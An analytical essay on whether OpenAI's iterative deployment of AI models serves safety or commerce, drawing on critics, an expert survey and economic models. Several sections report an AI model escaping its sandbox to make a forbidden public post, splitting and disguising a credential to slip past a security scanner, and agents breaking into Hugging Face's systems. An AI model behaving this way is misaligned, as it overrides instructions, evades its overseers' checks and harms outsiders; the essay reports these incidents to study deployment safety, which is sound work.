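# Is iterative deployment a safety strategy or a commercial rationale?

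## What iterative deployment is and why developers call it a safety measure

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems to real users, learning from how people use each one, and applying the lessons to the next. The term is most closely associated with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which counts the practice among its main safety principles. OpenAI argues that holding back AI systems also creates safety risks because some dangers appear only in use, even though companies are normally expected to hold back products they aren't sure are safe.

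### From training to release

To train a modern AI model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. Further training on human feedback makes the model follow instructions and refuse some requests.

The developer then tests the model before release. It runs evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored results, and conducts red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for more than six months between the end of training and the public release in March 2023, according to its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). The developer usually describes the tests and the known risks in a system card, a report published alongside the model.

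OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

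After testing a model, developers often deploy it internally, out of public view. Their own staff use it in their work before, or instead of, a public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own precautions. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and watches its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale.

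### What iterative deployment is not

Three neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with it, partly because developers often combine them.

In a staged release, a developer releases a single system in steps, to more people or in larger versions, and checks for problems between steps. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, gives the standard example of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. She explains that the time between steps is for monitoring malicious actors and researching possible harms, and that substantial research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model between steps. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before letting anyone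 download the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Restricted access limits who may use a model or some of its abilities. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers and researchers in June 2020 as a private beta and kept a waiting list until shortly before March 2022. Restricted access can be the first step of a staged release, as it was for GPT-3, or it can be permanent.

Ordinary software is also updated often, but its developers know more on release day about what they are releasing than AI developers do. The makers of a web browser, which may get a new version every month, know fairly exactly what each version does, and most of the feedback they receive is about bugs. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that, despite extensive testing, it could not predict all the useful things people would do with its models or all the ways people would abuse them.

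Iterative deployment differs from frequent release in that the developer applies what it learns from one system to the next. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and had filtered toxic material out of its training data less aggressively than it might have. It put more work into filtering the data for later models.

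### How release is supposed to make the next model safer

The first argument for iterative deployment is that it reveals risks developers missed or underestimated. Before GPT-3 had many users, OpenAI worried most about influence operations, meaning organised campaigns to spread misleading political content, and it built its guidelines and detection systems around the risks it had foreseen. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common.

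Real use can also show that an existing safeguard is the wrong one. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer outputs found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. It probably would not have learned this from a list of hypothetical threats.

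Developers can make such repairs only if they keep control of the model. OpenAI offers its most capable models through its own products and through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. It can therefore watch for misuse, block an account or add a filter. Solaiman points out that once people can download a model's weights, misuse becomes hard to track and users can more easily remove the safety controls. The feedback loop is much weaker for such models because the developer can still learn from them but cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

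Developers then have to turn these lessons into tests, or the lessons will not carry over to later models. OpenAI found that existing academic benchmarks often missed the risks it saw in practice. Some measured only one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although real users ask for free text. So it wrote new measures of toxic output and trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect hate speech, violence, self-harm and other forbidden content. It used both to improve its models' training data. This is the most concrete way one release could make the next system safer.

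The last part of the argument is that releasing capabilities in small increments gives people outside the company time to get used to them and lets lawmakers and critics argue about AI from experience. OpenAI claimed in 2023 that first-hand use had brought people into the debate more effectively than the company could have done otherwise. Society could benefit in this way even if the developer fixed nothing, but only if the increments were small and far enough apart. OpenAI did not specify how much time society needs.

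The early evidence from GPT-3 consists of specific cases, some of them unflattering to OpenAI, which makes them more credible. But they come from OpenAI alone, which published no rates of harm before and after its fixes and said that its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than answers. The company also claimed to have reduced harm only compared with "a more hands-off approach" to deployment. It did not compare its approach with testing longer and releasing later.

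In a more recent case, the whole loop ran inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it did things that the existing tests had not caught. In one instance, it was told to post the results of a programming contest only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest rules called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then made the public submission.

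In another instance it tried to get other systems' private solutions, but a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. It then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time was likely to miss the pattern.

OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It gave no counts, however, and warned that the model would not necessarily misbehave the same way twice.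 OpenAI restored limited access, and by July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

I find this the best illustration of the mechanism on offer, with two qualifications.

The users were OpenAI's own staff, so the case supports the claim that developers learn things from use that tests miss, but it leaves open whether those users have to be the public. A pause also does not undo a leak that has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the contest submission, but other entrants had seen it, and a string of later record-setting entries built on it. The leaked information was a harmless trick for training small models faster.

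### Why the argument needs gradual progress

All of this assumes that tomorrow's systems will resemble today's. OpenAI makes the assumption explicit in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once thought of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

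The two pictures lead to opposite policies. If a jump is coming, the system that follows it will have abilities that no predecessor had, and developers will learn little about it from how people misused earlier systems. They can then only practice, by treating present systems with more caution than their power seems to deserve. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to study the current one in use, and in OpenAI's words "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI observes that people saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety or as a chance to learn, depending on which picture they held.

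The argument depends on continuity in failures as well as in usefulness. One model's problems have to resemble those of the next, and a smooth rise in ability does not guarantee that. The long-running model is a small example. Earlier models that met a sandbox barrier stopped and went back to the user, so developers designing tests around them had little reason to look for a model that would keep trying to get past it for an hour. Limited deployment caught the problem, but developers had not predicted it from earlier deployments.

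OpenAI allows for some of this. It calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also expects that some models may carry unacceptable risks, in which case it might limit them to controlled settings or trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself.

Developers also have partial control over how gradual progress is. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) included "preventing capability jumps" in an early list of 37 safety measures. A developer following this measure would not deploy a model far more capable than any existing one, and would increase the computing power behind its largest models only in steps, for example by at most tripling it each time.

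### What surveyed experts said about staged deployment

That measure was not among the 27 that the researchers put to a wider group of experts in August 2024, but staged deployment was. The researchers defined it as starting with few applications and users, then widening access through an API as monitoring builds confidence in the model's safety. They approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey.

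Several respondents thought that releasing in stages would help to detect risks early. It lets a developer watch real effects on a small scale, notice dangers nobody had foreseen and adapt its safeguards before full release, and some noted that other industries and software makers already work this way. The objections were fairly practical:

- Some risks appear only with a large or varied population of users, so a small trial will miss them.
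- Someone planning serious misuse can wait for the full release.
- The method does not work for models whose weights anyone can download, and is less useful if the developer means to publish the weights later.
- A trial that misses a major risk may leave the developer with false assurance.

One respondent added that early access for a few creates inequality. Others stressed that the stages are hard to define and do little good unless the developer gathers the right information during them.

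The waiting problem seems to me the most serious of these, because the people a developer most needs to learn about have a reason to stay out of the trial.

Uuk and colleagues identified eight priority measures, and staged deployment was not among them. Independent audits and risk assessments before release, along with the sharing of incident reports, came out strongest. The survey is an imperfect guide here because only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, and the researchers asked everyone to assume that each measure was legally required, well implemented and overseen by a capable regulator. OpenAI adopted iterative deployment as its own policy, so the experts were rating a stricter arrangement than the one in dispute. They were also rating the staged release of a single model and were not asked whether the lessons would carry over to the next.

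OpenAI says that releasing successive models to the public is one way it makes AI safer. Its critics say that the policy mainly serves revenue, market share and fundraising, and that safety is the reason the company gives for it.

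## The critics' claim and the developers' replies

Several critics responded to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* soon after it appeared in March 2025. Beatrice Nolan (2025) collected some of their reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The critics all distrusted the company's emphasis on iterative deployment, but for different reasons.

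Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the statement felt like "marketing". In his view, it hyped AGI and gave OpenAI "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" when the company should have tested its models properly in a sandbox first. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly put profit above safety.

Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has raised concerns about AI's risk to humanity. He objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. He also saw the statement as part of OpenAI's wider push to minimize government oversight.

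Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from its earlier releases. He also thought OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better than its old ones. The company seemed to him to be preparing justifications for later actions that the old standards might not have allowed.

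The most sympathetic critic was the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He praised most of OpenAI's document and agreed that, for now and with proper precautions, making models available does more good than harm. But he considered the policy "primarily a business case, the same as everyone else's", and called it "essentially a coincidence" that the safety case currently supports the same decision.

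### The argument in four steps

None of the four critics sets out the whole argument, but their remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. Releasing a model brings its developer revenue, users and investment.
2. The release schedule that brings in the most is unlikely also to be the safest.
3. Iterative deployment nearly always recommends releasing.
4. So safety is not what drives the policy.

Developers hardly dispute that releasing models benefits them commercially. Mowshowitz cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, as an example. He thinks the launch's main effects were to bring OpenAI far more capital and attention, help turn it into a product company, and set off a surge of spending on language models everywhere. In his view, these effects had little to do with whether AI progress is gradual or sudden.

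The claim about schedules is one case of a more general suspicion. The physician Gregory Lewis described it in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), using the example of people deciding which charities to support. He imagines a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, he says the opera is best for that too. She has reason to suspect that he likes opera and is looking for arguments to justify donating to it.

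Lewis's point is partly statistical. If the options' scores on profit and safety are unrelated, the most profitable option will be the safest only by chance. With ten possible release dates, that would happen one time in ten. If the scores match perfectly, the most profitable date is also the safest. Most real pairs of considerations fall in between, so options that score well on one tend to score well on the other, but the best option on one usually isn't the best on the other.

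He gives two reasons for this. Many options are nearly as good as the winner on the first measure, and one of them will probably beat it on the second. And pushing for the top score on one measure eventually means sacrificing the other, as elite runners and elite throwers train in ways that make them worse at each other's events. Release dates plausibly work the same way. A developer that rushes out an untested model will damage its business, so some testing serves both profit and safety. After a certain point, though, another month of testing adds a little safety but loses the developer a month of sales.

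Lewis also explains that a coincidence is less surprising, and need not worry anyone, when there are few options, when the two considerations are closely linked, or when someone claims only that an option is good on both counts, not that it is best on both. A reply to Lewis, *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, goes further. It argues that people who give great weight to the far future and people who don't might well choose the same projects, and that nobody should find this suspicious. It presents the argument as vague musings and does not claim that the choices actually coincide.

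OpenAI's written claim is fairly modest. It said in 2025 that deployment aids safety if progress is continuous, but not that its own pace of release was the safest one available. Lewis's suspicion has little force against the modest claim and a lot against the stronger one, so for the argument to work, critics have to show that OpenAI relies on the stronger claim.

The premise that the policy nearly always recommends release can be checked against which models developers have held back and why. By Mowshowitz's standard, iterative deployment is valuable only if the developer also uses it to find out when to stop. He worries that a company that waits for visible harm will act too late, because AI abilities are growing exponentially.

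Even if all of this is true, it shows only that commercial interest would have been enough to produce the policy. Safety may also have played a part, since people often have two sufficient reasons for doing the same thing. But the policy's existence is poor evidence of concern for safety, because a company without that concern would have adopted it too.

### Reply: release really does make AI safer

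The most direct reply to the critics is that profit and safety are closely linked. In November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended iterative deployment as the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks emerge only when the public uses a product. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reported his remarks, which he made at the DealBook Summit, a business conference in New York. In August he had said on a podcast that OpenAI had made more safety progress than its critics expected because it shipped to real users, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

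Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told the same conference how the company had reached this view. When it launched its first API, the team debated whether to withhold its systems from the public until they were finished. Brockman found that prospect the most frightening, and did not want to be responsible for switching on such a system without first trying more controlled versions.

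Brockman's story is persuasive against building in secret until the end, but it compares that plan only with releasing in steps. By Lewis's reasoning, this matters because with only two options, it is unsurprising that the more profitable one is also the safer. Developers have many other options, such as testing for longer, starting with trusted users, or letting only their own staff use a model. OpenAI let only its own staff use its long-running model, and still concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

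The case that Altman had to defend in November fits his argument even less well, because OpenAI had not deployed the model involved to the public. In July 2026, agents running on that unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Altman called the incident a mistake, and at the conference he presented such episodes as lessons learned. The incident does show that real-world events reveal problems that laboratories miss, but OpenAI learned from it by harming an outsider that had not agreed to take part. The California attorney general has sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that the company tested a dangerous product without adequate supervision. OpenAI disputes this.

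It is also unclear whether this lesson could only have been learned from real-world experience. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI had been talking about AI's hacking abilities since February but had not used its models to test its own sandbox. Brockman answered that the agents had been in a sandbox and had found very creative ways out. He also said that OpenAI's engineers had started thinking about the problem early in the year and had built a more secure sandbox from first principles. He thought that checking a few months sooner, with weaker models, would have achieved much less. That may be true, but it concerns when to run a security test, and a company can run one without releasing anything.

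Trager's doubt applies here too, because Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI releases that felt to him like jumps: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research. Altman's 2026 document *Our Principles* promises, "We will learn quickly and course-correct." Correcting course is a sound approach to mistakes that a developer can reverse, but Mowshowitz is concerned about releases that nobody can undo. He finds it strange to respond to great uncertainty about a model's safety by releasing it.

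### Reply: wide access is itself a protection

Brockman and Altman also argue that holding models back creates dangers. Brockman told Stratechery that the instinct to restrict models with strong hacking abilities had made defenders lose time, because the field kept advancing while they weren't protecting themselves. He also thinks it is very important that such abilities not be confined to a few laboratories forever.

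If this is right, wider access increases both safety and revenue, which would explain why safety and commercial interests both favor it. But Brockman's reasoning does not quite support that conclusion. He wants defenders to have time to use the new abilities before attackers get them. A developer can provide that time only by giving defenders access first, which is an argument for restricted access followed by a wider release.

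In October 2026 Altman defended openness on different grounds, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it (The Business Times, *Should accept some bad things happening*). He would reject an arrangement in which one laboratory kept the technology, even if it prevented every hack and scam and shared the benefits, because he expects people to do far more good with it than harm.

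Developers who make this defence give up the claim that release is the safest course and argue instead that its benefits justify its harms. This is a respectable position, and many people hold it about cars. It also fits OpenAI's 2025 statement, which says iterative deployment is meant partly to put the benefits of AI into people's hands, a purpose separate from safety. These developers no longer have to explain why profit and safety coincide, but they do have to answer Chaudhry, because the people who bear the harms may not be the ones who chose to accept them.

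### Replies about money, rivals and stopping

Developers can reply that releases do make money, and that the money pays for safety work. Brockman came close to this when he described Astra, the first model that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing. He said that a great deal of that computing goes into safety and alignment, and that only a company with very large revenues can afford it. OpenAI's budget would show whether its revenue has in fact paid for safety work. Even if it has, the reply is incomplete, because it would justify selling any profitable product and gives no reason to release a particular model this month rather than next. If Mowshowitz is right about ChatGPT, its launch brought in money but also drew far more spending into the field, so a developer that funds safety work this way may also be shortening the time available for it.

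Another reply is that rivals would release anyway, so a company that waits loses customers and makes nobody safer. Brockman expects attackers to gain today's leading AI abilities eventually, whatever OpenAI does. Altman tends to treat competition as a problem to solve. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, from November 2026, he says that OpenAI and Anthropic don't really know what the other is doing, and he calls racing "in the fog of war" a bad thing. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he had written in September that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

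The appeal to rivals is flawed because it replaces the original justification. A company that releases a model because others would is protecting its position, and it would do so even if it learned nothing from users. The appeal also depends on rivals' plans being fixed, which they aren't. Mowshowitz argues that a laboratory that gets everyone into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready changes the others' decisions as well as its own. He was struck by how much the exact timing of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, affected how people saw the race.

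OpenAI's leaders have also begun to reply that their policy sometimes requires them to stop. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* quotes Altman explaining the company's decision to slow parts of its research in 2026 by saying that safety is "more important than any company's momentum". Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* relays his promise that he would, if necessary, tell investors he was making a decision "extremely against your financial interest". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, wrote that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had hurt it competitively.

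These statements only partly answer the claim that iterative deployment always favors release. The promise to investors concerns a decision that Altman has not yet had to make on that scale. OpenAI did pause in September, but the pause applied to training and testing, and it followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company. Altman drew a lesson from this, writing in September that earlier safety frameworks had concentrated on the deployment of finished models and that developers now need new tools for the period before deployment. OpenAI therefore writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe, before the training runs it expects to raise a model's abilities substantially. This lesson is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, because a policy of learning from release could not have provided that protection.

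### A suspect reason can still be a good one

The remaining reply is that a profitable policy can be the right one, and that a commercial motive for believing a claim doesn't make the claim false. Even if commercial interest led OpenAI to think that real use exposes hidden risks, real use may still expose them.

Lewis agrees that the man who loves opera might be biased and right, and that rejecting his argument because of where it came from would be a fallacy. But he thinks the source still matters. A religious apologist who lays out the case for and against God will probably have picked evidence that favours belief, so a listener who weighs only the arguments she hears will end up with a slanted picture. A reader should therefore take OpenAI's examples seriously and also ask which examples it had no reason to publish. Judges without a stake can help, such as the experts surveyed by Uuk and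 colleagues, few of them from industry, who favoured independent audits over staged deployment.

### Withholding a model can be publicity too

People have also suspected self-interest when a developer withheld a model. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing the danger of misuse, and many academic researchers thought it had exaggerated that danger. Nolan reports that some suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the model's power and guarantee headlines, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

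Altman has since made a similar accusation against others. In the August 2026 podcast he described people in the field who promise cures and cheap goods while asking the public to give up its influence over the future in the name of safety. He said this reasoning ends up as a way to "justify a lot of power seeking behavior". He named nobody, though some journalists thought he meant Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Next Web pointed out that Altman himself had once written that AI might cure cancer given enough computing power.

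He complained at the DealBook Summit that a company cannot win. If OpenAI talks about extra precautions, people accuse it of trying to capture its regulators or slow innovation, and if it talks only about going faster, they beg it not to kill them. He has a point, because a critic who sees self-interest both in releasing a model and in withholding it cannot learn anything from what companies do. A better test is how much the company gave up with each choice. OpenAI had no paying users for GPT-2 in 2019, so it gave up little by holding the model back and gained a good deal of attention. The same decision about a product with millions of subscribers would be much harder to dismiss as publicity.

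### Pretext, rationalisation and real agreement

The charge that safety is not the real reason for releasing models can mean several things. OpenAI's leaders may be using safety as a pretext, knowing that they release models for other reasons. They may be rationalising, in that they believe the safety argument but would not have accepted it if it had meant keeping a profitable product off the market. Or releasing models may in fact help both safety and profit.

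Unlike pretext and rationalisation, which are claims about what people think, real agreement is a claim about the world. It can be true whatever anyone thinks, because wishful thinking can lead to a correct belief.

Marcus's words "marketing" and "excuse" suggest that OpenAI doesn't believe its own safety rationale. But his main complaint, that OpenAI releases things it has not tested properly, could be right even if the company does believe that rationale. The complaint requires only that more testing before release would have been safer, which would mean that profit and safety do not fully align.

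Chaudhry's objection to experiments on the public does not depend on whether OpenAI is sincere, since people can resent an honest experimenter as much as a dishonest one. His charge that OpenAI is trying to limit government oversight is a claim about motive, but it would fit a company that had convinced itself that oversight was unnecessary nearly as well as one that was lying.

Trager's technical point is that agreement breaks down when one system differs greatly from the last. His other remark, about justifications prepared for later use, comes closer to describing rationalisation, because a company that adopts a convenient standard early may come to believe in it sincerely.

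Brockman's account of the ChatGPT launch gives some support to that reading. He told Stratechery that GPT-4 had already finished training and that OpenAI wanted to test its serving infrastructure before releasing the model. That is an engineering reason, whereas in 2025 OpenAI discussed the launch as a possible opportunity to learn about safety. The two accounts are compatible, and Brockman had been asked how popular he had expected ChatGPT to be, so he had no need to list every reason. Still, a safety reason that becomes prominent after the decision is what one would expect from rationalisation.

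Personal wealth does not answer the question either. Brockman holds OpenAI shares worth at least $30 billion and Altman is known to hold none, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Yet the two defend iterative deployment in much the same terms. People can also have a strong interest in a company's success without owning any of it.

Mowshowitz assumes less than the other critics. He accepts that releasing models currently serves both profit and safety, and he does not accuse anyone of lying. He argues that OpenAI makes its release decisions for business reasons, so it will probably keep releasing models after safety considerations weigh against doing so.

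## Economic models of releasing early in order to learn

Developers and their critics disagree partly about whether the most profitable release date is also the safest. Economists have built mathematical models of a similar question. They typically compare how fast a firm would spread a technology that may turn out to be harmful with how fast a "planner" would, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. Most of the models cover how widely people adopt a technology, not when a company launches a product, so they apply to iterative deployment only by analogy. But to build them, economists have to specify how anyone discovers the harm, which both sides of the dispute tend to leave vague.

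### When harm shows up only in use

The model closest to OpenAI's argument comes from the economist Joshua Gans. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that society may learn very little from a pause.

His model has two periods. In each, the planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. With probability *p*, AI is harmful, and full adoption also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing this during the first period equals the adoption rate, so the planner learns nothing at zero adoption. When adoption reveals no harm, the planner grows more confident that AI is safe.

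Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. If the planner adopts fully at once, any harm is certain to show, and the planner can drop AI in the second period. The expected value of doing this is

*b* − *pd* + *δ*(1 − *p*)*b*

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the first period's expected result, and the last is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves safe. Take some invented numbers: a benefit of 1, damage of 3, a weight of 0.9 and a 35% chance of harm. A planner who could learn nothing would refuse AI, because each period would lose 0.05 on average. A planner who learns from use accepts that small loss in return for an expected gain of about 0.59 in the second period. With these numbers it is worth adopting AI fully even if the chance of harm is as high as 49%, compared with 33% when there is nothing to learn.

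If society can't reverse adoption, learning is worth less, because the planner can use it only to decide on further adoption. Learning has no value at full adoption, which reveals everything but leaves no choice to make, or at zero adoption, which reveals nothing. It is most valuable in between, so the planner often does best with partial adoption. With the same numbers, the planner would start at about 46% adoption. If the chance of harm were only 25%, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt fully, while one who could would start at about 78%.

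These figures follow from Gans's payoff function. Some solution formulas in his January 2024 manuscript don't match that function, apparently because of algebra errors, but the directions of the effects he reports for these cases hold.

Gans then compares learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, where evidence arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. The table shows how each affects first-period adoption, compared with having no way to learn. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more.

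| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Through time or laboratory work | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment belongs in the top left cell, as long as the company can withdraw or repair a model. Developers that publish their weights are in the right-hand column from the start. OpenAI is also in that column for any harm that outlasts the model, such as a leaked secret or a habit that schools can't undo.

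Gans thinks laboratory testing works well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they do for drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test might show that AI makes school assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop later. This is a good reason to expect that some of what matters about a chatbot will become known only after release.

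Gans's assumption that learning rises in step with adoption is more doubtful. A limited group of OpenAI staff discovered that the company's long-running model broke out of its sandbox, so a developer can sometimes learn a lot from a few users. If so, much of the benefit of early release is available at small scale. Gans seems to lean this way in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, where he recommended small-scale experiments to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

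The model also leaves out firms. Gans states that it describes what a planner should do, and he adds that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that private incentives to learn about AI's harms are generally weaker than society's. A company can therefore cite his result in favour of early release only if it can also show that it would make the same choice as the planner.

### When harm comes to light with time

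*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) does include firms, and it starts from the opposite assumption about learning. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and each of these will suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

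The planner learns simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The planner's estimate falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from switching, which is the current chance of disaster times the chance of getting stuck times the damage from being stuck. As the chance of disaster falls, the planner lets more sectors switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. In the model's numerical example, where half of the sectors that switch would get stuck, full adoption takes about 40 years.

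If the new technology improves faster, full adoption in the example takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because a technology that improves quickly also does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

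Firms follow the same rule as the planner, except that each counts only the damage that falls on itself. As a result, they switch to the new technology too early, and sectors sometimes switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest taxing use of the technology by the amount of damage that firms ignore, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

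The 40-year figure is unreliable as a forecast, because the starting probability is double the median answer in a survey about existential risk from AI and the rate of learning is a round number. The assumption that learning doesn't depend on use is also disputable. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it only as a "not unreasonable" simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach society about misuse, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

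Their point about firms depends much less on how learning works, because a firm that ignores most of the damage will undervalue anything that reduces it, including lessons from use.

### Learning in both ways

People presumably learn about real AI systems both by using them and as time passes. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both from scaling up a technology and from waiting, but can never scale it back. The firm may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly. It may also know more than the regulator.

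They find that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that rises or stays the same as evidence comes in. The firm is free to choose any scale below the cap. The regulator has little reason to make the firm expand faster, because a firm inclined to take too much risk will hold back only when caution is worth even more to everyone else.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for side effects that become visible only after both enough use and enough time. These are especially difficult for iterative deployment. If a chatbot's effect on its heaviest users takes a year to appear, a developer that releases a new model every few months will have replaced that chatbot several times before learning of the effect.

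In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling.

Other researchers model the order in which people get access. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider an AI model that helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Releasing it to everyone at once can leave defenders working just to keep up with attackers, whereas releasing it to defenders first gives them a period of protection before the full release. The laboratory then weighs the benefit of a longer period against what it loses by delaying the full release. Brockman makes a similar argument about defenders.

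### What competition does to caution

So far, firms have been hasty because the harm falls on other people. Competition can make them hasty even when it falls on themselves.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. Building a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Seeing a rival succeed is worth something in between, depending on how much the teams dislike each other (their "enmity").

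A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, these two effects balance at a safety level of

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity, and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have only half as much enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

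Teams in the model take more risk when they know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. The model has no release dates, though, and its teams learn nothing about harm. It shows why competitors would cut precautions, but not whether an early release would have taught them something useful.

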